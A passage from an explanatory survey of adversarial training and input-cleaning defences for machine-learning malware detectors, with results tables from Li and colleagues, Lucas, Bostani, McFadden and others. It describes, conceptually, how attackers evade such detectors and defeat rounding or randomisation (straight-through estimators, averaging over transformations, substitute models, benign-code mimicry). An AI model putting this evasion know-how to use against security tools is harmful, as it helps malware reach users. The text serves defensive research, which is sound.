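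The toy detector from the section on evasion can illustrate one round of adversarial training. Its score was 1.2D − 0.8E + 0.5F − 1, and the attack changed a malicious program's call counts from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0), which lowered the probability of malware from 0.87 to 0.35. One update on both versions, with a step size of 1, changes the score to 2.11D − 0.15E + 0.63F − 0.22. The altered program now gets a probability of 0.85, so the detector catches it. But the probability for a benign program that calls D once and E twice rises from 0.20 to 0.83, which causes a false alarm. Benign programs in the training data would move the weights back towards their old values, but catching altered malware still conflicts with avoiding false alarms wherever that malware resembles harmless software.

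The inner search finds a bad change, but not necessarily the worst one. A network trained against a weak search can resist that search and still fail against a better one. A thorough search takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues ran 100 steps on their Android data, so each weight update needed about a hundred extra gradient computations.

### When the defender does not know the attacker's changes

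The min-max objective requires the manipulation set, *M*(**x**), which entrants in the challenge could not determine because the organisers had replaced the names of all the API calls with integers. Li and colleagues therefore used a variant they call adversarial regularisation, which allows any small change, even one that no working program could produce.

For a small limit η on the size of the change, the worst loss is approximately

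max *L*(*F*(**x** + **δ**), *y*) ≈ *L*(*F*(**x**), *y*) + η‖∇*L*‖\*,

where ‖∇*L*‖\* measures the size of the gradient. If the limit applies to each feature separately, this measure is the sum of the gradient's entries, ignoring their signs. In the toy detector the sum is 0.325, so letting each count move by 0.1 should raise the loss by about 0.033. The actual rise is 0.036. Training on such changes penalises steep gradients, and the loss becomes flatter around each training program.

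The loss may be flat near a program but steep further away, and an attacker who adds an import or a permission moves a feature all the way from 0 to 1. The "small" changes could also be fairly large in practice. On the Android data, the search took 60 steps of about 0.01 each, so it could move a feature by roughly 0.6, more than half the distance between absent and present.

### The framework of Li, Li, Ye and Xu

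Deqiang Li, Qianmu Li, Yanfang Ye and Shouhuai Xu built their challenge entry on six principles. The defender should learn as much as possible about the attack and simulate whatever remains unknown. The defence should aim to withstand the best white-box attack. It should average the probabilities from several networks. It should also transform the input to shrink the attacker's changes; Li and colleagues reduce every count to 0 or 1, depending on whether it reaches a threshold. The fifth principle is adversarial training, which they compare to a vaccine. The sixth is to learn a representation that reflects what the malware does and ignores superficial changes.

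For each network, training goes as follows:

1. Pick a random share of the features and convert their values to 0 or 1.
2. Take a small batch of programs and add "salt-and-pepper" noise, which sets a few randomly chosen features to their minimum or maximum.
3. From that noisy starting point, search for a change that raises the loss. Repeat from several starting points and keep the version of each program with the highest loss.
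4. Update an autoencoder so that it reconstructs the original programs from the altered ones.
5. Update the classifier on the original and altered programs, then take the next batch.

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a feature vector into a shorter one, and a decoder, which reconstructs the original from it. A denoising autoencoder has to reconstruct the clean vector from a damaged one. Li and colleagues minimise

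‖*ae*(**x** + **ε**) − **x**‖² + ‖*ae*(**x**′) − **x**‖²,

where *ae* is the autoencoder, **ε** is random noise and **x**′ is the adversarial version. In the 2018 version of their paper, the classifier consists of the trained encoder and an output layer, so it works on the compressed vector.

When the noise is random, the best reconstruction is a weighted average of the clean vectors that could have produced the damaged one. If two programs are equally close to a damaged vector and one is nine times as common as the other, the best reconstruction lies nine tenths of the way towards the common one. This averaging removes isolated unusual features, but it may not help against an attacker who imitates benign software, because the nearest common programs are then benign.

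### Results on Android apps

Li and colleagues first tested the framework on the cleaned Drebin collection of 5,615 malicious and 42,333 benign apps. They used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Each app's 10,000 features were already binary, so the conversion step had no effect. The full defence combined adversarial training, the autoencoder and an average of five networks. Each network used all the features and all the training data, which had worked best in preliminary tests, so the networks differed mainly in their random starting weights.

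The white-box attacks, which used full knowledge of the network, reduced the undefended version's accuracy on 800 malicious apps to between 0% and 12%. The next table shows the share of altered apps that four hardened versions still recognised as malicious under the same attacks. The averages for the first three versions are calculated from the published results.

| Attack | Small arbitrary changes | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and autoencoder | Full defence |
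|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry, best of ten benign apps | 14.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 79.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.0% | 97.0% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| Grosse | 16.6% | 60.8% | 81.1% | 91.8% |
| Bit gradient ascent | 91.5% | 97.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 16.6% | 61.1% | 81.5% | 91.8% |
| Projected gradient, largest entry | 21.9% | 69.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% |
| Projected gradient, divided by length | 82.1% | 93.6% | 91.1% | 91.6% |
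| Projected gradient, signs | 89.8% | 90.4% | 85.5% | 73.6% |
| Projected gradient, Adam | 89.6% | 95.1% | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Average | 57.6% | 81.4% | 86.2% | 89.1% |

Adversarial training alone was weakest against mimicry and against three attacks that change a few features by a full step: Grosse, bit coordinate ascent and the largest-entry attack. Li and colleagues had trained the network against the Adam attack, which spreads its changes more widely, and they think the training rarely included concentrated changes. The autoencoder and the ensemble removed much of this weakness. But averaging five networks lowered the defence's result against the sign-based attack from 85.5% to 73.6%.

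Li and colleagues summarise the full defence by its average accuracy, 89.14% against white-box attacks and 98.49% against grey-box ones. An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so the lowest figure in the column, 73.6%, is more informative. The grey-box average also includes random changes, which had not fooled even the undefended network. All the figures are for altered feature vectors, and the ten-app check suggested that some of these would not give a working app.

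The results suggest that the attacks missed some damaging changes. Against the network trained on small arbitrary changes, which had the gradient masking described earlier, both bit gradient ascent and the Grosse attack did more damage from a substitute than directly. Under the Grosse attack, the network recognised 11.8% of apps when the attack came from a substitute and 16.6% when it was direct. The results for ordinary adversarial training also suggest missed changes. The largest-entry attack can add or remove features, so it should be at least as strong as bit coordinate ascent, which is the same attack limited to adding them. Yet the network recognised 69.5% of apps under the largest-entry attack and 61.1% under bit coordinate ascent. The true worst-case recognition rates are therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

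The defence raised the false positive rate from 0.32% to 2.46% and the share of unaltered malware caught from 96.3% to 97.5%. Most of the extra false alarms came from adversarial training, since the autoencoder alone had a false positive rate of 0.45%. In the earlier example of 100,000 files with 100 malicious ones, the full defence would raise about 2,460 false alarms, and only about one alert in 26 would be genuine. Li and colleagues did not adjust the undefended network to the same false positive rate, so some of the measured robustness may come from flagging more apps.

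### The blind test

The challenge's organisers calculated macro F1 separately for the unaltered and the adversarial test samples. An entry's final score was the harmonic mean of these two scores, so it could not win by doing well on only one group.

Li and colleagues' entry averaged ten networks, each using half of the features. All ten were trained on samples with small arbitrary changes, and four also used the autoencoder. The entry put 2,245 of the 3,133 test samples in the largest class. It won with a final score of 0.736, which combined a macro F1 of 0.883 on unaltered samples with 0.630 on adversarial ones.

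Once the organisers had released the labels, the team built a smaller version with five networks and measured what each part contributed. (The paper's abstract credits the 76.02% accuracy in the last row to the winning entry, but it belongs to this later version.)

| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | Macro F1, unaltered | Accuracy, adversarial | Macro F1, adversarial | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
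| Undefended network | 96.24% | 0.889 | 63.46% | 0.350 | 0.502 |
| Features reduced to 0 or 1 | 95.80% | 0.880 | 63.79% | 0.355 | 0.506 |
| Training on small changes | 95.66% | 0.880 | 72.02% | 0.589 | 0.706 |
| Both | 95.62% | 0.879 | 75.22% | 0.599 | 0.712 |
| Both, five networks | 95.93% | 0.886 | 76.02% | 0.630 | 0.736 |

Training on samples with small changes produced most of the improvement, raising macro F1 on adversarial samples by 0.24. Reducing features to 0 or 1 had little effect by itself. Accuracy on unaltered samples barely changed. This contrasts with the false alarms on Drebin, but this data has no benign class, so false alarms could not occur.

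Accuracy understates how useful the defence was. If the adversarial samples had the same mix of classes as the training data, a rule that always predicted the largest class would be about 69% accurate, better than the undefended network and only seven percentage points below the ensemble. The rule's macro F1 would be about 0.16, compared with 0.630 for the ensemble, so the ensemble did recognise the rarer types of malware under attack. When Li and colleagues copied samples from the rare classes to make the training data less unequal, a single network's macro F1 under attack rose from 0.562 to 0.589, but its accuracy fell from 77.11% to 72.02%.

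They compare the 76.02% with the 98.49% average from the grey-box test on Drebin, and conclude that the main barrier is not knowing the attacker's manipulation set. The gap could also come from differences in platform, features and number of classes between the two tests. A comparison within Drebin, using the same data and attacks, supports the conclusion better. The network trained on the attacker's actual manipulation set averaged 96.9% against the grey-box attacks, while the one trained on small arbitrary changes averaged 69.0%.

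Li and colleagues also found overfitting. After about ten passes through the training data, the network's loss on the adversarial test samples began to rise sharply, while its loss on unaltered samples hardly changed until nearly 100 passes. They concluded that the network was memorising the particular changes its own search had produced. A defender could stop training early, but would need examples of the real attack to know when to stop.

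### Training on real executables

The challenge represented programs as lists of counts. Detectors that take a program's raw bytes as input are a harder problem, because a careless change to a single byte can break the program. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained such a detector on Windows programs altered by three known white-box attacks, which don't change what the programs do. The first attack replaces instructions with equivalent ones. The second moves blocks of code elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect, and the third appends bytes to the file.

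For comparison, they also trained detectors on the same kinds of changes chosen at random. The table gives the attacks' success rates on 100 malicious programs, with the best result in the last column.

| Attack | Original detector | Trained on random changes | Trained on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving blocks of code | 90% | 78% | 5% |
| Appending bytes | 84% | 79% | 30% |
| Replacing instructions | 26% | 26% | 6% |

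Training with random changes helped little or not at all, so the inner search for damaging changes is essential, but it can be less thorough than the attacker's. When Lucas and colleagues allowed only one pass of code-moving per training example, the success rate of the full attack, with up to 200 passes, fell from 90% to 30%, and with ten passes it fell to 9%. Training on one attack also gave some protection against the others, and a detector trained on all three came close to the best result for each.

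These figures are more convincing than Li and colleagues' because Lucas and colleagues reset each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, so a detector could not appear robust just by flagging more files. However, the attacks apply only to 32-bit programs that are not packed.

### Whether the training examples have to be realistic

If an attacker can only make changes that keep the program working, training a detector on other changes might waste effort or damage accuracy. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* by training more than 1,000 Android detectors. They compared two attacks that edit features freely with two realistic ones. The realistic attacks were PK-Greedy, which is the code-transplanting attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, and EvadeDroid, which works without knowledge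 of the detector. Some detectors resist an attack even without adversarial training, so they subtracted that initial robustness from their results.

The benefit of training on realistic attacks depended on the features. With Drebin's many binary features, most of which are zero, training a deep network on PK-Greedy added 63.6 percentage points of accuracy against PK-Greedy but only 0.3 against EvadeDroid. Training on an unrealistic attack worked better overall, adding 59.3 and 48.4 points respectively. With RAMDA, a smaller and denser set of features, training on EvadeDroid added 86.0 points against PK-Greedy and 84.8 against EvadeDroid, compared with at most 17.7 points with Drebin's features.

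Among the detectors that used RAMDA, Bostani and colleagues linked strong robustness to an overlap between the features that the training attack altered and those that the real attack altered. A smooth decision boundary did not reliably indicate robustness. They also found many cases in which EvadeDroid did more damage than PK-Greedy, although PK-Greedy has full knowledge of the detector. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' proof that the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any other, because the proof assumes that both attackers can make the same changes, and EvadeDroid and PK-Greedy could not.

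### When the attacker learns new changes

Li and colleagues blamed their result in the challenge on unknown manipulations. McFadden and colleagues tested this explanation directly in 2026 with REPLICANT, their attack that learns to add fragments of benign code to Android malware. They first hardened seven detectors over 15 rounds of training. One group of detectors trained on REPLICANT's examples and the other on examples from a greedy attack, which adds whichever fragment helps most at each step. They then attacked the detectors with full knowledge of them.

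| Detectors trained on | Success of REPLICANT | Success of greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The greedy attack reuses a few fragments, so its examples lack variety. REPLICANT tries many combinations while learning, and on average, detectors trained on its examples also resisted the greedy attack, which was not used in their training. However, the greedy attack still succeeded 51.2% of the time against one of these detectors.

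McFadden and colleagues then repeated the training with only half of the code fragments. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had the same half. They gave the attacker the remaining fragments in stages, and by the end REPLICANT succeeded 91.3% of the time. Nothing else about the attack had changed, so the result strongly supports Li and colleagues' reading. An attacker who finds new harmless code to copy can undo most of the training's benefit.

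Robustness to one attack carries over even less to attacks of a different kind. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* studied a Windows detector that turns each program into an image and updates monthly. Training on MalGuise, an attack that reroutes calls within the program, reduced that attack's success rate from 13% to between 3% and 5%, but projected gradient descent on the image still succeeded every time. Training on projected gradient descent gave no consistent protection against MalGuise.

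The size of the changes used in training also matters. When training allowed each pixel to move by at most two grey levels out of 255, the best version of the defence let through about 70% of attacks that could move pixels by up to eight levels, at a false positive rate of 2%. Training with a limit of eight reduced this to 9%. A program would probably stop working if all its bytes were shifted, so these attacks measure the model's sensitivity and are not a practical threat in themselves.

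*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found a similar limit in Magika, a production classifier. Adversarial training helped when the attacker could change five bytes, but as that number grew, examples built on the public version of the model again fooled the hardened private version. The study adds that attackers can apply the same training to their own substitute models.

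Detectors also need updates because malware changes over time, but an update can weaken robustness. McFadden and colleagues updated detectors with 400 newly labelled apps each month for three years. This kept hardened detectors more accurate, but the success rate of a fixed REPLICANT attacker rose from 0.1% without updates to 19.4% with them. Including new adversarial examples in every update kept the success rate at 0.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary updates. The attacker did not adapt to the updates, so a real attacker would probably succeed more often.

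### What robustness costs

The studies measure the cost in different ways, but most of them found some loss on unaltered files.

| Study | Performance on unaltered files | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Android | False positives rose from 0.32% to 2.46% | 100 search steps per update |
| Lucas and colleagues, code-moving attack | Detection fell from 96.1% to about 95%, at 0.1% false positives | One to ten days per pass through the data, with over 140 parallel workers |
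| Bostani and colleagues, free edits to Drebin features | F1 fell from 0.861 to 0.726 for a linear model, but rose from 0.889 to 0.897 for a deep network | At most 0.09 seconds per example |
| McFadden and colleagues, REPLICANT training | Average F1 in the first month fell from 0.804 to 0.748 | 15 rounds of attack and retraining |
| *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, MalGuise training | Detection fell by up to 4 points, or by 32–44 points if older malware was also altered | 3.2 times normal, or 76.8 times |

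Bostani and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of adversarial training depends heavily on the type of model. A linear model has one weight per feature, so it can't learn to recognise altered malware without also changing how it scores every benign program with the same features. A deep network can curve its decision boundary around the altered samples.

Training on stronger attacks can also make a detector worse. Lucas and colleagues found that training on larger amounts of appended data cut the share of ordinary malware their detector caught from 96% to 17%, at the same false positive rate. The attack also succeeded more often than before, because the threshold for flagging a file had to rise so far that altered malware easily scored below it.

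Most of the computing time goes into generating realistic examples. Lucas and colleagues estimated that one pass through their data with the original instruction-replacing attack would take 31 years on one worker. Realistic attacks on Android apps take over 200 seconds per example. Bostani and colleagues reduced this to about one second by calculating in advance how each change affects the features, but one pass of training on PK-Greedy could still take 15 hours. At an antivirus company, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues could not apply adversarial training unchanged to a model that classifies dynamic-analysis reports (*How to train your antivirus*, 2024). They used reinforcement learning to alter the programs themselves.

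Adversarial training takes less computation when the altered files do not have to run. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) changed the bytes with the most influence on the detector's output, even though the resulting files would not run. An earlier version of this idea severely reduced accuracy on ordinary files. The new version keeps the altered files closer to the originals, imitates real attacks better and discourages the detector from relying on a few bytes. Compared with adversarial training on working programs, it produced detectors that were on average 54% more robust and 7% more accurate on unaltered files, with 91% less computation. The strongest attack succeeded less than 20% of the time, and the detectors still caught over 95% of unaltered malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

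## Cleaning the input before classification, in software and in hardware

A defender can change the input instead of changing the classifier through adversarial training. A function *T* transforms each feature vector before classification, so the product computes *F*(*T*(**x**)) instead of *F*(**x**). Ideally, *T*(**x** + **δ**) equals *T*(**x**), while malware and benign software remain distinguishable. DeepArmour's TF-IDF weighting and Li and colleagues' denoising autoencoder both take this approach.

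*T* cannot distinguish an attacker's changes from the original content. It removes fine detail or unusual features even from unaltered malware, and it leaves an attacker's changes in place if they are large or ordinary enough.

### Rounding the features

The simplest transformation is binarisation, which Li and colleagues used in their challenge entry to reduce each count to 0 or 1. The toy detector from the section on evasion had the score 1.2D − 0.8E + 0.5F − 1, and its malicious program made call D twice, F once and E never. With a threshold of 1 and the same weights, two possible changes have these effects:

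| Attacker's change | Counts | After binarisation | Probability of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.67 |
| Remove one D | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.67 |
| Add one E | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.48 |

Binarisation erases the removal of D, but the added E survives and the detector labels the program benign. Without binarisation, the attacker had to add three E calls. Binarisation made this attack easier because it also erased the second D call, which was evidence of malware. Retraining would adjust the weights, but the addition of a previously absent call would still survive binarisation.

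Bit-depth reduction is a finer version of the same idea. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, reduce an eight-bit value to *b* bits with the rule

*Q*(*x*) = round(*x* / 2⁸⁻ᵇ) × 2⁸⁻ᵇ.

With four bits, this rounds every value to a multiple of 16, so 100 becomes 96. If an attacker raises the value to 103, it still rounds to 96 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 105, it rounds to 112, so a change of 5 reaches the classifier as a change of 16. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi state that changes smaller than half a step (8 here) have no effect, but this is true only of values in the middle of a step.

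Both methods are forms of feature squeezing. In *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum*, Usama, Qadir and colleagues (2019) describe feature squeezing as merging different feature vectors into one, which leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to search. Squeezing suits images, where attackers make many tiny changes, but rounding cannot undo an import added to a malware file without discarding that feature.

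### How rounding hides the gradient

Rounding can stop a gradient attack without making evasion any harder. In the toy example, raising the count of E from 0 to 0.1 leaves the binarised vector unchanged, so the loss stays the same and its gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore fails, although one extra call would have been enough to evade the classifier. This is an extreme case of the gradient masking that Li and colleagues found in one of their networks.

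An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it with a straight-through estimator, which keeps the rounding when computing the detector's output but ignores it when computing the gradient. In the example, the gradient is then positive for E, so the attacker adds an E and checks the result on the full system.

If the transformation is random, the attacker can average over many random versions of it, a method called expectation over transformation. The search becomes

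max E[*L*(*F*(*T*(**x** + **δ**)), *y*)], over all **δ** in *M*(**x**),

where E is the average over the random choices in *T*. An attacker can also avoid the hidden gradient entirely by querying the detector or attacking a substitute model.

Defensive distillation failed in a similar way. According to Usama and colleagues, it hid the gradients between a network's raw scores and its softmax output, but Carlini and colleagues devised attacks that evaded it.

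### Removing features at random

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, set randomly chosen features to zero before the network processes them. This method, random feature nullification, resembles dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Unlike dropout, it continues when the detector is in use after training, with a new selection for each file.

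They tested it on Windows audit logs with 10,000 features, each recording whether an event or short sequence of events had occurred. The attacker knew the network and could add up to ten features to a malicious program. At a removal rate of 80%, about two of the ten additions remain on average, and all ten are removed about 11% of the time.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered files | Altered malware caught |
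|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 30.00% |
| Adversarial training | 92.68% | 26.07% |
| Random removal of 80% | 93.08% | 62.30% |
| Both | 94.81% | 68.77% |

Surprisingly, a detector can lose four fifths of its features and remain 93% accurate. Wang and colleagues link this to the sparsity of the data. Many features probably also carry overlapping information, so the remaining fifth is often enough.

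The attack was weaker than it could have been because the attacker guessed one random selection and computed the gradient for it, which left only about a fifth of the features to choose from. Averaging the gradient over many selections would have made all the features available and favoured additions that work under most selections. Wang and colleagues call their defence theoretically guaranteed, but their analysis shows only that one guess is unlikely to match the selection in use. An attacker who averages does not need a match. An attacker whose file fails can also submit it again and get a new selection.

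Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, tested random feature removal on a much smaller dataset of 398 Android apps with 330 permission features. It reduced the success rate of two iterative versions of the fast gradient sign method from 100% to between 10% and 14%. But the network also missed 85.6% of unaltered malware, up from 11.7% without the defense. An attack that repeatedly adds the most influential feature still succeeded every time, though this means little when most malware evades the detector without any changes. With so few features, each one probably matters more than in Wang and colleagues' data, and a lower removal rate might have done less damage.

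### Rounding more when the classifier is unsure

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's defence tries to limit this damage by intervening mainly when the classifier is uncertain. The main network classifies each file ten times with different random parts switched off, and the variance of its answers measures the uncertainty. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the file goes to a second model, which examines 368 "raw" features such as byte frequencies and hashes of the import table. The trust-based override then combines the two models' probabilities. The uncertainty also sets the rounding: eight bits below 0.1, six bits from 0.1 to 0.3, and four bits from 0.3 upwards.

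The last setting, rounding to four bits, cannot occur if the network outputs probabilities, as the published algorithm specifies. The variance of ten numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, or 0.28 with the usual correction for small samples, which is too low to trigger that setting. The measured system therefore used other thresholds or another scale, or it never rounded to four bits.

They trained the system on 600,000 Windows files from EMBER and tested it on 200,000, with 2,381 features per file.

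| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered files | Average attack success | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 72.3% | 1× |
| Ordinary feature squeezing | 90.9% | 58.2% | 1.3× |
| Adaptive rounding only | 90.8% | 44.5% | 1.3× |
| Override only | 91.2% | 42.1% | 1.4× |
| Adaptive rounding and override | 91.0% | 34.4% | 1.76× |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 28.6% | 10× |

The combined defence halved the attacks' success with less than a fifth of the computation that adversarial training needs. It still caught 93.0% of unaltered malware, the same share as the undefended network. The headline speed of 1.26 million files per second covers only the network's own computation. With the full defence, the system processed 11,638 files per second, compared with 20,475 for the undefended network, and both figures exclude feature extraction time.

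The false positive rate is a more serious problem. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi define accuracy as the share of benign files classified correctly, so an accuracy of 91.0% would mean that the system wrongly flags 9% of them. If the 91.0% instead covers all files and half of them are malware, the false positive rate is about 11%. Either figure is roughly a hundred times the 0.1% that Lucas and colleagues allowed their detectors.

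An adaptive attack on the defence combined a straight-through estimator with averaging over the random parts of the network. It used at most 50 queries per file and succeeded 31.5% of the time. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method that searches for the smallest change that flips the label, succeeded 37.2% of the time without either technique. An attack designed around the defence should do at least as well as a general one, so the adaptive attack was probably too weak to measure the defence's limits.

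The defence does least when the network is confident, so a stronger attack could look for a change that makes the network confidently wrong. The system would then skip the second model and hardly round the features. The Carlini–Wagner test instead stopped as soon as the label flipped, close to the decision boundary, where the network is likely to be uncertain and the defence strongest. The second model is also a limited safeguard, because its byte frequencies and import data overlap with the features that the main network uses.

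### Malware as greyscale images

Some classifiers turn a program into an image by treating each byte's value as a shade of grey and arranging the bytes in rows. A 64-kilobyte file fills a square of 256 by 256 pixels. Programs from the same malware family share code, so their images often have similar textures, and a network designed for photographs can learn to tell families apart. The files differ in length, so the software usually resizes the images to a standard size.

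Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Cognitive Self-Organizing Networks*, attacked a malware classifier to show the risk of building machine learning into communications networks. Cognitive self-organising networks are meant to configure, manage and protect themselves. The researchers knew of no standard malware classifier for these networks, so they built one to stand in for the network's learned functions.

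The researchers used 9,458 images from 25 malware families. They shrank each image to 28 by 28 pixels and trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns. The attacker knew the network's design and parameters. The fast gradient sign method cut accuracy from 98.39% to 1.87%, and a repeated version cut it from 97.22% to 0.90%. An attack that changes the most influential pixels cut accuracy from 98.28% to 7.83%.

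It is doubtful that these images correspond to working programs. Usama and colleagues state that they changed only uninitialised data and zero padding, so that the malware would still run. Yet the third attack changed 88% of the pixels on average. Shrinking a 100,000-byte file to 784 pixels combines about 128 bytes into each pixel, so changing most of the pixels would mean rewriting bytes throughout the program. The paper also reports that all 784 pixels had values above zero, whereas a pixel made only of zero padding would be zero. The results show that the network is very sensitive to changes in its input, but not that real malware could evade it. Like the AICS data, the collection contains no benign files.

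They tried adversarial training but not input cleaning. With the largest changes and longest training they tested, adversarial training brought accuracy back to 97% under the single-step attack but only to 31% under the repeated one.

### Later findings on image-based classifiers

Attacks on image-based classifiers have since become more realistic. *Q-MALDetect* (2026) describes a move from unrestricted pixel changes to changes that keep the program working, such as inserting instructions with no effect into Linux programs. These limits can sharply reduce an attack's success, as they did against the image-based detector in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*

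How software arranges the bytes seems to matter less for accuracy on unaltered files. *A Comparison of Selected Image Transformation Techniques for Malware Classification* (2025) tested eight conversion methods with seven classifiers and found that several gave comparable results.

Robustness is a much bigger weakness. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data and attacked them with malware altered in ways that should keep it working. The attacks rewrote part of the header or inserted content, some of it from benign programs, with up to 500 queries per file. The robustness score, from 0 to 1, summarises how much altered malware a detector still catches as the number of changed bytes grows.

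| Detector | F1 at deployment | F1 on files from 2019–2022 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a network that takes raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv, a network that takes raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18, a network that takes images | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The image classifier was nearly as accurate as the best detector at deployment but had almost no resistance to attack. One likely reason is that inserted bytes move everything after them. Adding 4,096 bytes near the start of a file pushes the rest of a 256-pixel-wide image down by 16 rows, and resizing then changes the scale. Several networks that take raw bytes also scored below 0.2 for robustness, but Ponte and colleagues still advise against adapting image classifiers to malware detection.

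### A defence in memory hardware

Cleaning an image in software takes time, which matters if a detector has to stop a program before it runs. In a 2022 thesis, Shukla, in *Design of Secure and Robust Cognitive System for Malware Detection*, proposes building the defence into resistive random access memory (RRAM) instead. An RRAM cell stores a value as an electrical resistance. A grid of cells can hold a neural network's weights and also do its arithmetic. The input arrives as voltages, each cell passes a current proportional to its voltage and its conductance (the inverse of resistance), and the wires add up the currents:

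*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *V*ᵢ*G*ᵢⱼ.

Here *V*ᵢ is the voltage for feature *i*, *G*ᵢⱼ is the conductance that stores a weight, and *I*ⱼ is the weighted sum. Shukla studies how attacks affect a reconfigurable RRAM system with different learning algorithms and device characteristics, then uses the same system to reduce the attacks' effects, so the input needs no separate cleaning step in software.

RRAM cells store weights imperfectly, so an attack computed on the exact weights may not work on the device. But small errors are unlikely to stop an attack that has some margin. In the toy detector, the altered counts (1, 1, 0) gave a score of −0.6. If the hardware stored the weights 1.2 and −0.8 as 1.3 and −0.7, the score would be −0.4 and the program would still evade detection. Larger errors would disrupt more attacks but also cause more mistakes on ordinary files. An attacker could prepare for the errors by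 averaging over many simulated devices, as with any other random transformation.

Hardware may also save only a modest amount of time. In Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's tests, ordinary feature squeezing raised the median time per file from 12 to 16 milliseconds. Hardware could remove that delay, but this alone would not make a classifier harder to fool.

### What stronger attacks have done

Defences that look strong against standard attacks often fail against attacks designed for them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) retested eight Android malware detectors that record each feature of an app as present or absent. Some of the defences add a second model that flags suspicious inputs instead of cleaning them. The attack on these defences searched for the fewest feature changes that would make the detector classify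 malware as benign and keep the second model's suspicion score below its threshold.

The strongest of these defences, PAD-SMA, had kept the success rate of 15 gradient attacks below 16.55%, with no limit on the number of changes. The new attack succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changed features, 89.79% with up to 50, and 94.56% with no limit. The results for small numbers of changes are the most worrying, because a real program might stop working if changed without limit. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered only feature vectors, so some of the smaller sets of changes might also be impossible to make in an app.

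Rounding had also made earlier attacks look weaker than they were. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi developed a better way to convert the fractional values from a gradient search to 0 or 1 and applied it to the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attack's success rate rose from 49.45% to 100% against an undefended network and from 8.25% to 36.82% against PAD-SMA. The defence had not changed, so much of its apparent strength in the earlier test came from the attack's poor rounding.

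Research on images gives more direct evidence about input cleaning. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that work from images of web pages. Compressing each image as a JPEG kept accuracy at 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression, but only 8.3% against one who did. Adding random noise gave 39.6% and 12.1% respectively. Both defences helped against uninformed attackers, but lost most of their benefit when the attacker accounted for them.

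Diffusion-based purification, a more elaborate form of cleaning, can also fail. It uses an image-generating model to add noise to an input and then reconstruct a clean version. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that an attacker can design changes that survive purification, even when purification visibly alters the image. Changes computed with one purifier also worked against others, so hiding which purifier a product uses may give little protection.

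A secret can still help if the attacker cannot easily reproduce what it does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for Magika, a file-type classifier, that relies on a small set of secrets, much as encryption relies on a secret key. Against the defended production model, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. This protection depends on the secrets staying private, and an attacker who can query the system may still learn enough to find a change that works.

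## Classifiers with provable guarantees

Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Testing can show only that the attempted attacks failed. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that a leading machine learning conference accepted nine papers on defences against adversarial examples in 2018, and other researchers had defeated six of those defences before the conference took place.

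### What a certificate covers

Let *N*(**x**) be the set of all inputs that differ from **x** by no more than the limit. A certificate for **x** is a proof that

*f*(**x**′) = *f*(**x**) for every **x**′ in *N*(**x**).

*N*(**x**) differs from the manipulation set *M*(**x**). The defender chooses *N*(**x**), usually because its shape makes a proof possible, while *M*(**x**) depends on what the attacker can do to a real program. If *M*(**x**) lies entirely inside *N*(**x**), evasion is impossible, but any change outside *N*(**x**) may still succeed.

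The proof also shows only that the model's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A model that labels every file benign would pass for any limit. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test files that the model labels correctly and for which the proof holds. This is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under every attack within the limit, including attacks not yet invented. Accuracy under real attacks is often higher than this bound, because most proof methods use worst-case estimates for anything they cannot calculate.

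### Voting over pieces of a file

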